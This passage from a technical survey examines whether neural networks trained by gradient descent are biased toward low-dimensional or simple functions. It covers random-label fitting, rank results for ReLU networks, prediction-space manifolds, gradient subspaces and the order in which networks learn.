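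To explain the failure, Movahedi and colleagues averaged over many random networks to find which input directions an architecture's output tends to respond to. Fully connected ReLU networks have no preferred directions on average, though a single network may respond more to some directions than others. ResNets respond mainly within a limited subspace. ResNet18 learned the circles when both axes of the plane lay in that subspace, but when one axis lay outside it, the network fitted the training data using noise from other directions.

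In the simple networks that Movahedi and colleagues analysed, the first changes in sensitivity during training follow the data's covariance, restricted to the directions that the architecture already favours. In a wide, fully connected network with one hidden layer and many inputs, the changes follow the covariance alone. They conjecture that the restriction lasts throughout training, and their experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR-10 support this. An architecture can therefore favour particular directions without favouring low dimension in general. For example, ResNet18 failed on a target with two relevant directions because its architecture did not favour those directions.

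## The case that there is no general bias toward low dimension

If the favoured directions vary with the architecture, there may be no general bias toward low dimension. The first argument for this view is that networks can learn data containing no pattern.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks without changing any other setting. A small version of the Inception image classifier, with 1.6 million weights, still matched the random labels on 100% of the training images. It scored 9.8% on new images, about as well as guessing among ten classes, compared with 85.8% when trained on the true labels. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of more than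 a million random labels from 1,000 classes, without being tuned for the task.

Training therefore sets no fixed limit on the number of modes a network can learn. In a linear model, a random labelling has, on average, the same squared component in every mode, so fitting n examples perfectly requires all n modes.

Training speed also poses a problem for the view that the data's spectrum keeps training low-dimensional. Changing the labels doesn't change the input correlation matrix. If that matrix's eigenvalues set the learning speeds, random labels should take far longer to fit than real ones, because much more of a random labelling lies in the modes with small eigenvalues. But Zhang and colleagues found that random labels took longer to fit by only a small constant factor. Presumably either the network's kernel has a flatter spectrum than the pixels do, or the network's features change in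 a way that speeds up learning in those modes.

The random-label experiment does refute one explanation of generalisation, that gradient descent can reach only a small subset of the functions a network can express. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, if that subset were small enough, statistical learning theory would guarantee similar training and test errors on every task. Test error on random labels is bound to be high, so training error would have to be high too. In the experiment, training error was close to zero.

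This argument does not rule out a preference among perfect fits. Linear regression with more weights than examples can also fit any labels, yet gradient descent started from zero weights always finds the solution with the smallest norm. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks again fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels instead of jumping to chance. The networks were evidently learning the real pattern as well as memorising the random labels.

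A network can fit random labels and still have a low dimension by at least one measure. The same paper proves that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any outputs for n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The proof projects the inputs onto a single direction, chosen so that no two land on the same point, and places a kink just before each point. The first kink affects every output, the second affects every output except the first, and so on, so the outgoing weights can be solved for one at a time. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, this takes 103,072 weights. The function has up to 50,000 kinks and may be pure memorisation, but it depends on only one input direction.

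### Low rank with leaky ReLU units

Exact results for small networks change with the activation function. A leaky ReLU unit returns its input z if z is positive and γz otherwise, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, analysed two-layer networks of these units that separate two classes, with only the first layer trained. They assumed that the inputs are nearly orthogonal. For n inputs of length 1, the condition is

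3n · max |xᵢ · xⱼ| ≤ γ³

where the maximum is over all pairs of different inputs. If gradient flow reaches a low enough loss, the weights then converge in direction to a very simple arrangement. All hidden units with a positive outgoing weight become identical, and so do all those with a negative one, which gives the first weight matrix a rank of at most 2.

The boundary between the classes is also exactly linear. The output is positive when the leaky ReLU of one linear function exceeds the leaky ReLU of another. Because a leaky ReLU always increases with its input, this happens exactly when the first linear function exceeds the second.

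The theorem requires the inputs to be very nearly orthogonal. With 100 examples and γ = 0.5, no two inputs can have an inner product above 1/2,400, and random inputs would need on the order of a hundred million dimensions to meet this condition. Nearly orthogonal inputs of equal length also have an almost flat spectrum, so the low rank in this theorem cannot come from spectral decay in the data.

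### A counterexample with two data points

With ordinary ReLU units, gradient flow can fail to find a low-rank fit even with only two training examples. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) proved this for a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, trained on squared error.

Let the inputs be x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), which are about 127° apart, and let the targets be (1, 0) and (0, 1). A ReLU network can fit these points with a first weight matrix of rank 1. Suppose the hidden units have weights (1, 0) and (−5/3, 0). The first unit outputs 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, because the ReLU turns −0.6 into 0, and the second outputs 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. These outputs match the targets, so the output layer can be the identity. The resulting function depends on only one input direction.

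Gradient flow finds a different fit. An example can change a hidden unit's weights only if the unit is active on it, and always along that example's input. Suppose all the weights start tiny, with the first unit active only on x₁ and the second only on x₂. The first unit's weights then grow along x₁. Since the inputs are more than 90° apart, this makes the unit's response to x₂ more negative, so it never becomes active there. The second unit's weights grow along x₂ in the same way.

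Gradient flow also preserves the difference between the squared lengths of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so both lengths end up close to 1. The rows of the first weight matrix are then approximately the two inputs, (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). Its singular values are 1.26 and 0.63, so it is not close to rank one either.

Timor and colleagues prove that this is not limited to one starting point. For any two inputs of length 1 that are between 90° and 180° apart, with linearly independent targets of length 1, gradient flow from small enough weights never converges to a perfect fit whose first matrix has rank one. In the example, "small enough" means hidden-unit weights shorter than about 0.39 and outgoing weights shorter than 0.5. If the outgoing weights start at zero, another of their theorems implies that at least a quarter of random starts in the example lead to a perfect fit that is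 far from rank one. They also ran 288 simulations with inputs just over 90° apart. Training reached a near-perfect fit in 79 of them, and none of the 79 was close to rank one.

The counterexample concerns rank and the number of input directions. It does not rule out a bias toward few hidden units, because one unit cannot fit these targets and both solutions use two. It therefore does not contradict the step-by-step account, which for ReLU networks is about the number of units rather than rank.

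A preference for small weights would also explain the outcome. The squared weights sum to 4 in the solution gradient flow finds, and to at least 4.47 in any rank-one fit. But in Razin and Cohen's matrix-completion example, the norm grew without limit while the effective rank fell, so neither low rank nor small norm describes both cases.

### The examples a neuron keeps

A ReLU network can also stop learning from some of its examples. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed this for regression with one or two neurons in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*. An example has no effect on a neuron's gradient while the neuron is inactive on it, so once the set of active examples stops changing, training is linear regression on that set. The solution depends on which examples are in the set and on what the weights were when the set stopped changing.

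A single ReLU neuron is trained on two perpendicular inputs of length 1, x₁ and x₂, with labels 1 and −1 and a learning rate of 0.5. The weights start very close to zero, with the neuron slightly active on both inputs. The first step takes them to about 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The neuron is now inactive on x₂, so the coefficient of x₂ stays at −0.5 while that of x₁ rises to 1, giving final weights of x₁ − 0.5x₂. The smallest weights that fit equally well are x₁ alone, because a ReLU neuron cannot output −1 and the closest it can get is 0. With infinitesimal steps, the neuron would have become inactive on x₂ as soon as its output there reached zero, and the weights would have ended at x₁.

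Lai and colleagues prove that the same thing happens, with high probability, for n random inputs in a high enough dimension. They assume labels of bounded size, a suitable learning rate, and small initial weights that make the neuron active on every example. After the first step, the neuron stays active on all the positively labelled examples and becomes inactive on the negatively labelled ones. With two neurons of opposite sign, each stays active on the examples whose labels match its sign. The condition on the initial weights matters because a neuron that starts out inactive on a positively labelled example may never fit it.

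The final weights differ from the smallest solution by an amount proportional to √(n₋/v), where n₋ is the number of negative examples and v is the total variance of the inputs. Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as very close, which is true in absolute terms. But the smallest solution also shrinks as v grows, since under the same assumptions its length is roughly √(n₊/v), where n₊ is the number of positive examples. If half the labels are negative, the gap therefore stays a fixed fraction of that length however large v becomes.

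For less convenient data, sometimes not even an approximate rule holds. Timor and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Vardi and Shamir that, for a single ReLU neuron trained with squared error, there is no non-trivial function of the weights that gradient flow minimises on every data set.

These regression results count against the idea that one simple rule predicts what training finds. They are not evidence against low dimension, because a single neuron always depends on one input direction. They also have little bearing on sloppy data. The theorems for random inputs require an effective dimension, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², of at least a constant times n², where the λᵢ are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. If those variances fall geometrically with c = 0.5, the effective dimension is about 4, no matter how many directions there are.

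### Activations that favour complex functions

If a simplicity bias depends on the activation function, a different activation should be able to reverse it. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for such activations automatically. They represented an activation function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the activation held fixed, and an outer loop moved the points to improve performance on held-out data. Each round started from new random weights, so the activation could not specialise to one network. They measured complexity by total variation, which is how much the network's output rises and falls along a straight path between two training examples.

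On four standard image-classification datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the learned activations were about as accurate as ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant very similar to the widely used GeLU.

The results changed when the same networks had to predict the class as a number, such as outputting 7 for an image of a seven. Accuracy fell with every activation, but learned activations did clearly better than ReLU and produced more complex functions. On 16 sets of tabular data (tables of mixed measurements and categories), standard networks often did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied among these data sets, and simple functions did best on some.

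The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks such as modular addition. One activation trained on all of them together reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. For addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation converged about ten times faster.

Teney and colleagues also tested images that joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, where either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit alone. A learned activation could shift the preference toward the photograph, but with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digit, so the bias was harder to remove than on the other tasks.

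These experiments show that a preference for smooth functions is neither inevitable nor always useful, but they are weaker evidence about dimension. The activation learned for modular addition resembled a sine wave, and a function like sin(50x₁) has high total variation but depends on only one input direction. The networks were also small and fully connected. Teney and colleagues accept that the simplicity bias works very well on average.

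### Too many measures of simplicity

A more conceptual objection is that "simple" has so many meanings that a network will nearly always look simple by some measure. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several measures that researchers have used, including the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary, low frequency, the number of weights needed to learn a function, and how easily a linear model can read a feature from an untrained network. For example, someone who measured only the input directions of the network that memorises 50,000 random labels would report an extreme bias toward simplicity.

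Sterkenburg and colleagues go further and argue that a single function has no fixed simplicity. Its description length depends on the language used, and any function has a short description in some language. Counting parameters has the same weakness. The family sin(αx) has one parameter, but for any labelling of a suitably chosen set of points, however large the set, some α makes the function's sign match the labels. Almost any preference could count as a preference for simplicity under some description. In their view, calling such a preference "Occam's razor" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like a general principle of method.

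Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that compression bounds like the one Wilson sets out do not remove this assumption, because the bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be short in the language chosen beforehand. A smaller norm does not guarantee better generalization either. In an experiment with linear methods, Zhang and colleagues computed the perfect fit to MNIST with the smallest norm. Using raw pixels, it had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%.

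Paren replies that the measures probably agree closely except on specially constructed functions, since they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function. Three measures did agree on the random networks in *Neural Redshift*, but this is only limited support because none of the three measured dimension. A better safeguard is to choose the measure in advance and use it to make a prediction, as Mingard and colleagues did when they predicted the complexity of trained networks from the prior.

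### The reply that the bias is conditional

Few defenders of a bias toward low dimension claim that it is universal, and it need not be universal to be real. Mingard and colleagues even warn, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, that too strong a preference for simple functions would make complex ones hard to find.

Defenders most often name a small initial scale as the condition for the bias, and the step-by-step account also depends on it. Frei and colleagues tested its effect by training a two-layer network with 512 hidden units on CIFAR-10. They measured the stable rank of the first weight matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. With the default initial weights of the TensorFlow software library, the stable rank never fell below 74. With smaller initial weights, it quickly dropped to 3.25 and rose above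 10 only when the network began to overfit. A bias toward low rank that is strong with small initial weights can therefore be weak with an initialisation that many practitioners use.

Another condition is depth combined with small weights. Timor and colleagues prove that if a shallow ReLU network can fit the data, then the smallest-norm fit by a much deeper one has weight matrices that are, on average, close to rank one. They measure this by dividing a matrix's largest singular value by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared singular values). This ratio equals 1 only when the matrix has rank one. If a three-layer network whose weight matrices each have a Frobenius norm of at most 10 can fit the data, the average ratio is guaranteed to be at least 0.79 for a 30-layer network, but only at least 0.32 for a six-layer one. The theorem assumes that training finds the smallest-norm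 fit, which a penalty on large weights encourages but does not ensure.

Defenders also name conditions on the data. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data*, studied images in which some patches contain an object, drawn from a small number of perpendicular patterns, and the others contain only noise. They proved that the filters of a two-layer convolutional network reach a stable rank close to the number of those patterns, even when noise greatly increases the stable rank of the images. The proof requires small initial weights, bounded noise, and patches whose dimension is at least on the order of the fourth power of the number of images. No ordinary data set comes near that last requirement. The filters nevertheless behaved the same way in an experiment on MNIST images reduced to 20 principal components and surrounded with noise.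 As the noise increased, the rank of the images rose steeply, while the rank of the filters stayed near 20.

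## Do the functions reached in training stay low-dimensional?

The theorems so far concern small or simplified networks. In 2023, Mao and colleagues ran the largest direct test of whether ordinary networks stay low-dimensional in prediction space. They trained 2,296 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, optimiser, batch size, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), data augmentation and random initial weights. The six architectures included a fully connected network, several convolutional ones and a vision transformer. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave the 151,407 models mentioned earlier.

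The embedding captured 76% of the distance structure with three dimensions and 98% with 50. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, with 792 models in a space of about 50 million dimensions, the figures were 84% and 96%. The meaning of these percentages depends on how the team measured distance and built the embedding.

### From distances to dimensions

A classifier gives each class a probability. For a given image, the overlap between two models u and v is the sum over classes of √(pᵤpᵥ), which is 1 if the models agree exactly and 0 if they have no class in common. The Bhattacharyya distance averages the negative logarithm of the overlap over all N images:

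d(u, v) = −(1/N) Σₙ ln Σ_c √(pᵤⁿ(c) pᵥⁿ(c))

If one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the overlap is 0.89 and the distance is 0.11. Mao and colleagues use "ignorance" to mean the model that gives every class the same probability, and "truth" to mean the correct labels. With ten classes, the distance between them is 1.15.

The logarithm matters because overlaps multiply across images. Two models with an overlap of 0.99 on each of 50,000 images have a joint overlap of about e⁻⁵⁰². A distance based directly on the joint overlap would therefore put almost every pair of models at the maximum distance, whereas one based on the average logarithm is about 0.01 for this pair.

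The team calculated this distance for every pair of models, giving a table of about 23 billion entries. They then subtracted the row and column averages and multiplied by −½, a standard way to turn squared distances into inner products between positions. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix are the directions of the embedding, and each eigenvalue Λₖ measures how much its direction contributes. This method is principal component analysis starting from distances instead of coordinates, with the Bhattacharyya distance treated as a squared length. For example, three models with distances of 1, 1 and 4 would lie evenly spaced on a line, and one direction would reproduce all three distances.

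Some eigenvalues can be negative, because points in Euclidean space cannot always reproduce Bhattacharyya distances. Differences along the corresponding directions reduce the distance between two models. One of the top three directions for CIFAR-10 has a negative eigenvalue, so two models can look far apart in a plot and still make nearly the same predictions.

Explained stress is the share of the matrix that the top d directions preserve:

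1 − √(Σₖ₎d Λₖ² / Σₖ Λₖ²)

where the upper sum covers only the directions after the first d. A value of 76% means that those remaining directions account for 0.24², or about 6%, of the sum of squared eigenvalues. Squaring makes the measure lenient about a long tail of small eigenvalues. With one eigenvalue of 10 and a hundred of 0.1, a single direction explains 90% of the stress but only half of the variance. The CIFAR-10 result does not seem to depend on this leniency, since ordinary principal component analysis of the predicted probabilities put 91% of the variance in three directions.

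### A bundle of similar paths

Much of this structure comes from the endpoints that the runs share. Standard initial weights put a network near ignorance, and successful training takes it close to truth. Mao and colleagues tested how much of the embedding they could rebuild from four points: ignorance, truth, and the average models at an early and a late stage of training. After they excluded models far from the main manifold, the three dimensions defined by these points preserved distances about as well as the first eight dimensions of the original embedding. The manifold therefore consists largely of similar curves between two fixed points.

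Training paths vary somewhat even between networks that differ only in their initial weights. At the same stage of training, these networks are typically at a distance of 0.05 from their average. Because this distance behaves like a squared length, the corresponding length is about a fifth of that from ignorance to truth. Architecture affected the path most, though a large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one, only faster.

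Gradient descent may not cause the low dimension. The shortest path from ignorance to truth, along which the predictions for all images improve at the same rate, also lies largely within the top few dimensions, although none of the networks followed it. Mao and colleagues conclude that the low dimension does not result directly from gradient-based training.

A network can also be on the manifold and generalise poorly. The large residual networks and the fully connected ones both fitted nearly all the training images and had low-dimensional training predictions, but their median test errors were 9.6% and 39.7% respectively. On the test images, three dimensions captured 63% of the stress and 50 captured 95%, and the paths of different architectures were further apart than on the training images.

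### Flat spectra, random labels and unusual starts

The same paper includes controls that suggest the data's spectrum is not the only cause. Mao and colleagues drew 5,000 inputs from a 200-dimensional normal distribution, with variances that were either almost equal or fell geometrically with c = 0.5. A random two-layer network assigned each input to one of five classes, and they trained 160 networks on each kind of data.

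Both manifolds were low-dimensional. The paper's main text reports an explained stress of 87% in ten dimensions, but its appendix reports 99%. The appendix also reports a slightly lower figure for the sloppy inputs. A low-dimensional manifold therefore doesn't require a sloppy spectrum, which slightly raised the dimension in this experiment. This is consistent with the linear theory, in which a flat spectrum gives the straightest training paths.

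Training runs also stayed low-dimensional when the team used three random labellings of CIFAR-10. The networks in these runs were only memorising noise, so the low dimension was not a sign of simple functions.

They then retrained those networks on the true labels. Most came close to the usual path within about three passes through the training set. Three dimensions captured more than 87% of the stress for the whole collection. On test images, however, the retrained networks left the main manifold late in training and ended with higher errors.

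A wider spread of starting points raises the dimension. In the synthetic experiments, the team also used unusually large initial weights, which made the networks confident but arbitrary before training. With ten such starting regions, ten dimensions captured 85% of the stress, and the first few captured less than they did with fewer regions. The paths soon merged for sloppy inputs but stayed more distinct for inputs with a flat spectrum. In their 2025 theory paper, Mao and colleagues describe the manifold from unusual starts as not low-dimensional, a stronger claim than these figures support.

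The set of models at any one moment can be high-dimensional even when their training paths are low-dimensional. Mao and colleagues compared 200 networks from the unusual starting points before training and after 0.5% of it, and neither set had a low-dimensional embedding. The whole collection seems to be low-dimensional mostly because the runs share a long movement. The 2023 paper attributes the low dimension to the combination of the structure of typical data and the practice of starting every network near ignorance.

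The 2025 paper added linear classifiers to the CIFAR-10 embedding, some trained on raw pixels and others on a fixed nonlinear transform of the images. These classifiers did not fit the training set perfectly, but they traced out a similar manifold. An embedding computed from only the linear classifiers represented the full collection almost as well as one computed from all the models, though it represented the deep networks on their own less well. This supports using linear regression to model the training manifold. It also means that we can learn little from the manifold about how the function a deep network learns differs from a linear one.

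### Input directions in a single network

Testing for a bias toward simple functions requires a measure that applies to a single function, such as the number of input directions it depends on. Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, proved a theorem about this number for two-layer networks. The target depends on k directions of a d-dimensional input, and SGD trains the first layer with weight decay, using a new example at every step. The inputs are normally distributed with equal variance in all directions, so spectral decay cannot cause any low dimension that appears.

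For such inputs, the average gradient with respect to the first-layer weights W has the form

(H + λI)W + DU

The rows of U are the target's k directions, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and H and D are matrices that depend on the current weights. The term DU can move the weights only along the relevant directions. With a learning rate of η, an average step therefore changes the part of the weights that lies in all other directions, W⊥, to

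(I − η(H + λI)) W⊥

If λ is large enough and the steps are small, this shrinks W⊥ at every step, so training gradually removes the part of the random initial weights that lies in the irrelevant directions. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that SGD does this too, despite its noise. The number of steps SGD needs to get within a given distance of the relevant subspace grows in proportion to d. After T steps, the gap between training and test error is at most on the order of √(kd/T), however wide the network is.

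The weight decay is an explicit penalty, so this is not purely an implicit bias. Weights of zero also lie in the relevant subspace, so a network whose weights reach it has not necessarily learned the target. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that a ReLU network does learn the target when there is one relevant direction and the output always rises (or always falls) along it. The network then needs a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors.

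SGD can also fail to find the relevant directions. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) analyses losses so flat that the noise in each gradient outweighs the signal. The weights then move almost like a random walk. If they start nearly orthogonal to the relevant directions, they stay that way for many steps and the network learns almost nothing.

The target in the 2022 theorem is low-dimensional, so the theorem is about SGD finding the right directions. It does not cover a choice between a low-dimensional function and a high-dimensional one that fits equally well. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) examined such a choice in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They split each input into its part within a small subspace and the remainder. They call a network biased if replacing the remainder with that of another example hardly changes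 its output, even though a second network can classify accurately from the remainders alone. The last condition makes this a preference, because the first network must be ignoring information it could have used.

They prove that this happens for a family of data sets with two classes. A threshold on one input separates the classes. The other inputs separate them only nonlinearly, if at all, for instance by being 0 for one class and either 1 or −1 for the other. If gradient flow converges in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, in the feature-learning regime, then under some technical conditions the final function depends only on the first input, however many other useful inputs there are. For one specific data set, the predicted label depends only on that input in the kernel regime too.

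To test this on images, Morwani and colleagues used ResNet-50, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, to turn each image into a vector of 2,048 numbers. They kept ResNet-50 fixed and trained a hidden layer of 100 units on these vectors. For each trained network, they found a small subspace and swapped the parts of the vectors outside it between images. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap.

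| Data set | Directions kept, feature-learning regime | Accuracy | Directions kept, kernel regime | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% → 89.9% | 1 | 92.8% → 90.1% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% → 75.9% | 15 | 80.0% → 68.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% → 91.5% | 6 | 90.5% → 89.7% |
| MNIST digits joined to CIFAR-10 photographs | 1 | 99.7% → 94.2% | 2 | 99.7% → 99.5% |

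In the feature-learning regime, the subspace consisted of the strongest singular directions of the first weight matrix, and the effective rank of this matrix fell sharply toward the end of training. In the kernel regime, the matrix kept a high rank throughout, and the team had to search for a suitable subspace.

The remainders did contain useful information, since networks trained on them alone reached high accuracy. These networks made somewhat different mistakes from the original network. On two-class Imagenette, 79% of their mistakes overlapped with the original's, compared with 96% for a second network trained in the ordinary way.

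The swap changed the networks' raw outputs by 25% to 56% on average, more than it changed their labels. The small number of directions is also less striking given that a linear classifier needs only one direction for two classes and at most ten for ten classes, about as many as the hidden layer used. The hidden layer's inputs were features that a deep network had already learned for telling objects apart. A function of one such feature can depend on thousands of pixel directions, so these experiments do not establish that a network trained on raw images depends on only a few directions.

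Convolutional filters act on the images themselves. In their 2025 study of object patterns surrounded by noise, Zhang and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiment on CIFAR-10. The noise again greatly raised the rank of the images but not that of the filters. Because the noise flattens the data's spectrum, the rank of the filters appears to depend on the part of the image that predicts the label. In their theorem, filters grow in different directions depending on their random initial weights.

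But the filters do not reach the lowest rank that would work. Two filters with a combined rank of 1 can classify every image in the theorem's setting correctly. One points along the sum of one class's patterns minus the sum of the other's, and the other points in the opposite direction. Gradient descent instead found filters whose rank matched the number of informative patterns in the data.

### Gradients and curvature

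Low-dimensional gradients are a property of the weights rather than the function, though they are sometimes taken as further evidence of simplicity. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer reported in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) that the gradient soon comes to lie mostly in the subspace spanned by the Hessian's top few eigenvectors, roughly one per class. This subspace changes slowly, and the researchers suggested that learning may happen mostly within it.

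Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this suggestion on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer. They used ordinary SGD until the dominant part of the gradient averaged more than 95% of the whole gradient's length, then began discarding part of each step. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the part inside the dominant subspace. Removing that part instead left training as effective as before, even though it made up most of each step. The result also held before the end of training, since the convolutional network was classifying only about 53% of its training images correctly when they made the switch.

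Their explanation uses a loss with two weights, L = ½(1000x² + y²), which is shaped like a narrow valley with its floor along the y-axis. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely across the valley, yet y accounts for 0.125 of the remaining loss of 0.175. SGD noise keeps pushing the weights slightly up the steep sides. Most of each step only reverses this, and progress comes from the small part that runs along the floor.

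Song and colleagues tested the noise explanation directly, and the result supported it. When they switched to gradient descent on all the examples, with small steps, the gradient quickly left the dominant subspace, although the two methods followed nearly the same path through weight space. With large steps, the gradient aligns with the dominant subspace even without this noise, because the weights oscillate across the valley.

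Later work supports this division between progress and stability. *BSFA* (2025) reports that step size outside the dominant subspace strongly affects the speed of training, while step size inside it mainly affects stability. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained from the start without the dominant part often matched the accuracy of SGD, but training frequently diverged at larger learning rates. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives a range of step sizes that are too large to lower the loss in the steep directions but small enough to lower it in the others.

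Networks can also train well in other small subspaces. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) selects directions using the derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. Its test network trained well within about 300 directions in which training shrinks differences between starting points, but it needed about 4,000 when training leaves differences along the chosen directions almost unchanged. Neither number limits how complicated the learned function can be.

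In classifiers, the low rank of the Hessian may have more to do with the number of classes than with simplicity. Late in training, a network's hidden features for all the images of a class often converge to a single point, a phenomenon called neural collapse. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, derive the structure of the Hessian from this collapse. Their main model has several linear layers on top of features that can take any value, with squared error and a penalty on large weights and features. At the best solution for K classes of equal size, the Hessian of each hidden layer has exactly K² nonzero eigenvalues, all equal. With ten classes and a layer of 512 by 512 weights, the loss therefore curves in 100 of 262,144 directions. The part of the gradient that comes from the data lies in a K-dimensional space.

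This model includes the images' class labels but not the images themselves. The same result would therefore hold for random labels, as long as the classes stayed equal in size and the earlier layers were flexible enough to produce the required features. The main proof covers only the best solutions of the linear model. Garrod and Keating extend the results to ReLU layers, where full collapse is not the best solution but training often reaches it. They also confirm the predictions in standard image classifiers.

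### Language models

There are few comparable measurements on language models. Song and colleagues included a transformer, but it was trained only to classify sentences as positive or negative, on 1,000 examples. Learning capacity and spectral position have both been low in small language models, but neither measures how many dimensions a set of models occupies in prediction space, or how many input directions one model uses.

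Such a test may be computationally feasible, even though a language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) at every position in a text. Mao and colleagues found that an embedding computed from only 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images preserved most of the distances between models. For ImageNet, the embedding looked similar after they randomly combined the 1,000 class probabilities into a smaller set.

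The result could also be more informative than the one for CIFAR-10, where most runs end with predictions close to the same labels. Text can usually continue in several ways, so language models are normally still uncertain about many tokens when training ends. If their paths were still low-dimensional, a shared endpoint would explain less of the low dimensionality.

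## Does learning simple things first leave a lasting preference?

A network can learn simple patterns first and still end with a complicated function. If the complicated parts only take longer to learn, the early simplicity affects the result only when training stops before the network learns them. The preference lasts only if, after training has converged, the function is still simpler than others that would fit the data equally well.

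Delay and preference can occur separately even in linear regression. With two weights and two training examples whose inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), gradient descent learns the first weight 100 times faster than the second. But only one pair of weights fits both examples, so the order of learning doesn't affect the final weights. If the only training example instead requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, there is just one mode and therefore no order of learning, yet gradient descent from zero still reaches the solution with the smallest norm out of many.

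### Linear classifiers come first

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier can explain. They used plain SGD without explicit regularisation on four tasks with two classes each, three of them made from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Let F be the network's predicted label, L the linear classifier's and Y the correct one. The mutual information I(F; Y) is the number of bits that F provides about Y, and the measure is

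μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

where the last term is the information F adds for someone who already knows L. If that term is zero, the linear classifier explains all of the network's success.

On all four tasks, μ stayed close to I(F; Y) until the network had roughly matched the best linear classifier. For example, when the task was to tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, μ was 80% of I(F; Y) at that point, whereas it would have been 31% for a classifier of equal accuracy that made its errors at random. Small convolutional networks could replace the linear classifier in this comparison later in training, though the phases were less distinct. A six-layer one explained 72% of an 18-layer network's success at the corresponding point, compared with 40% for a random classifier of the same accuracy. The order is not inevitable, since SGD did not show this bias when it started from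 certain specially constructed weights.

After the linear phase, μ levelled off and did not fall, even when the network reached zero training error. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that SGD retains the simple classifier. The plateau is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because any classifier that labels every new image correctly has the same value of μ, however it reaches its answers. The network still correctly labelled the images that the linear classifier got right, but it may have stopped using anything like a linear rule.

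An even simpler phase can come before the linear one. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks first learn the best constant output. If 70% of the targets are 1 and the rest are 0, the network first learns to output about 0.7 for every input. They proved this for deep linear networks with bias terms, on data with suitable symmetries, and observed it in convolutional networks and in people who learned a similar task over three days.

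### From averages to higher-order statistics

A more demanding test uses images in which simple and complicated evidence conflict. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited images so that the pixel averages and covariances of one class matched those of another, while changing the pixels as little as possible. A network that relies on these low-order statistics should classify a truck with the statistics of a bird as a bird.

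When images were edited to match the statistics of another class, networks often assigned them to that class early in training. On CIFAR-10, a modern convolutional network did this with over 40% of the edited images after 1,024 of its 65,536 training steps, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. By the end of training, the networks had become much less sensitive to the edits, and the figure was often below 10%.

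Belrose and colleagues also generated random images that shared only the averages and covariances of each class. Early in training, networks classified many of these correctly, although the fake CIFAR-10 images look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs to a person. The networks later lost much of this ability, except on simple data such as MNIST, where the two statistics are enough to produce recognisable digits. Covariances determine the data's spectrum, so the early results fit the view that the spectrum guides learning, but the later loss is a problem for any claim that the spectrum determines the final function.

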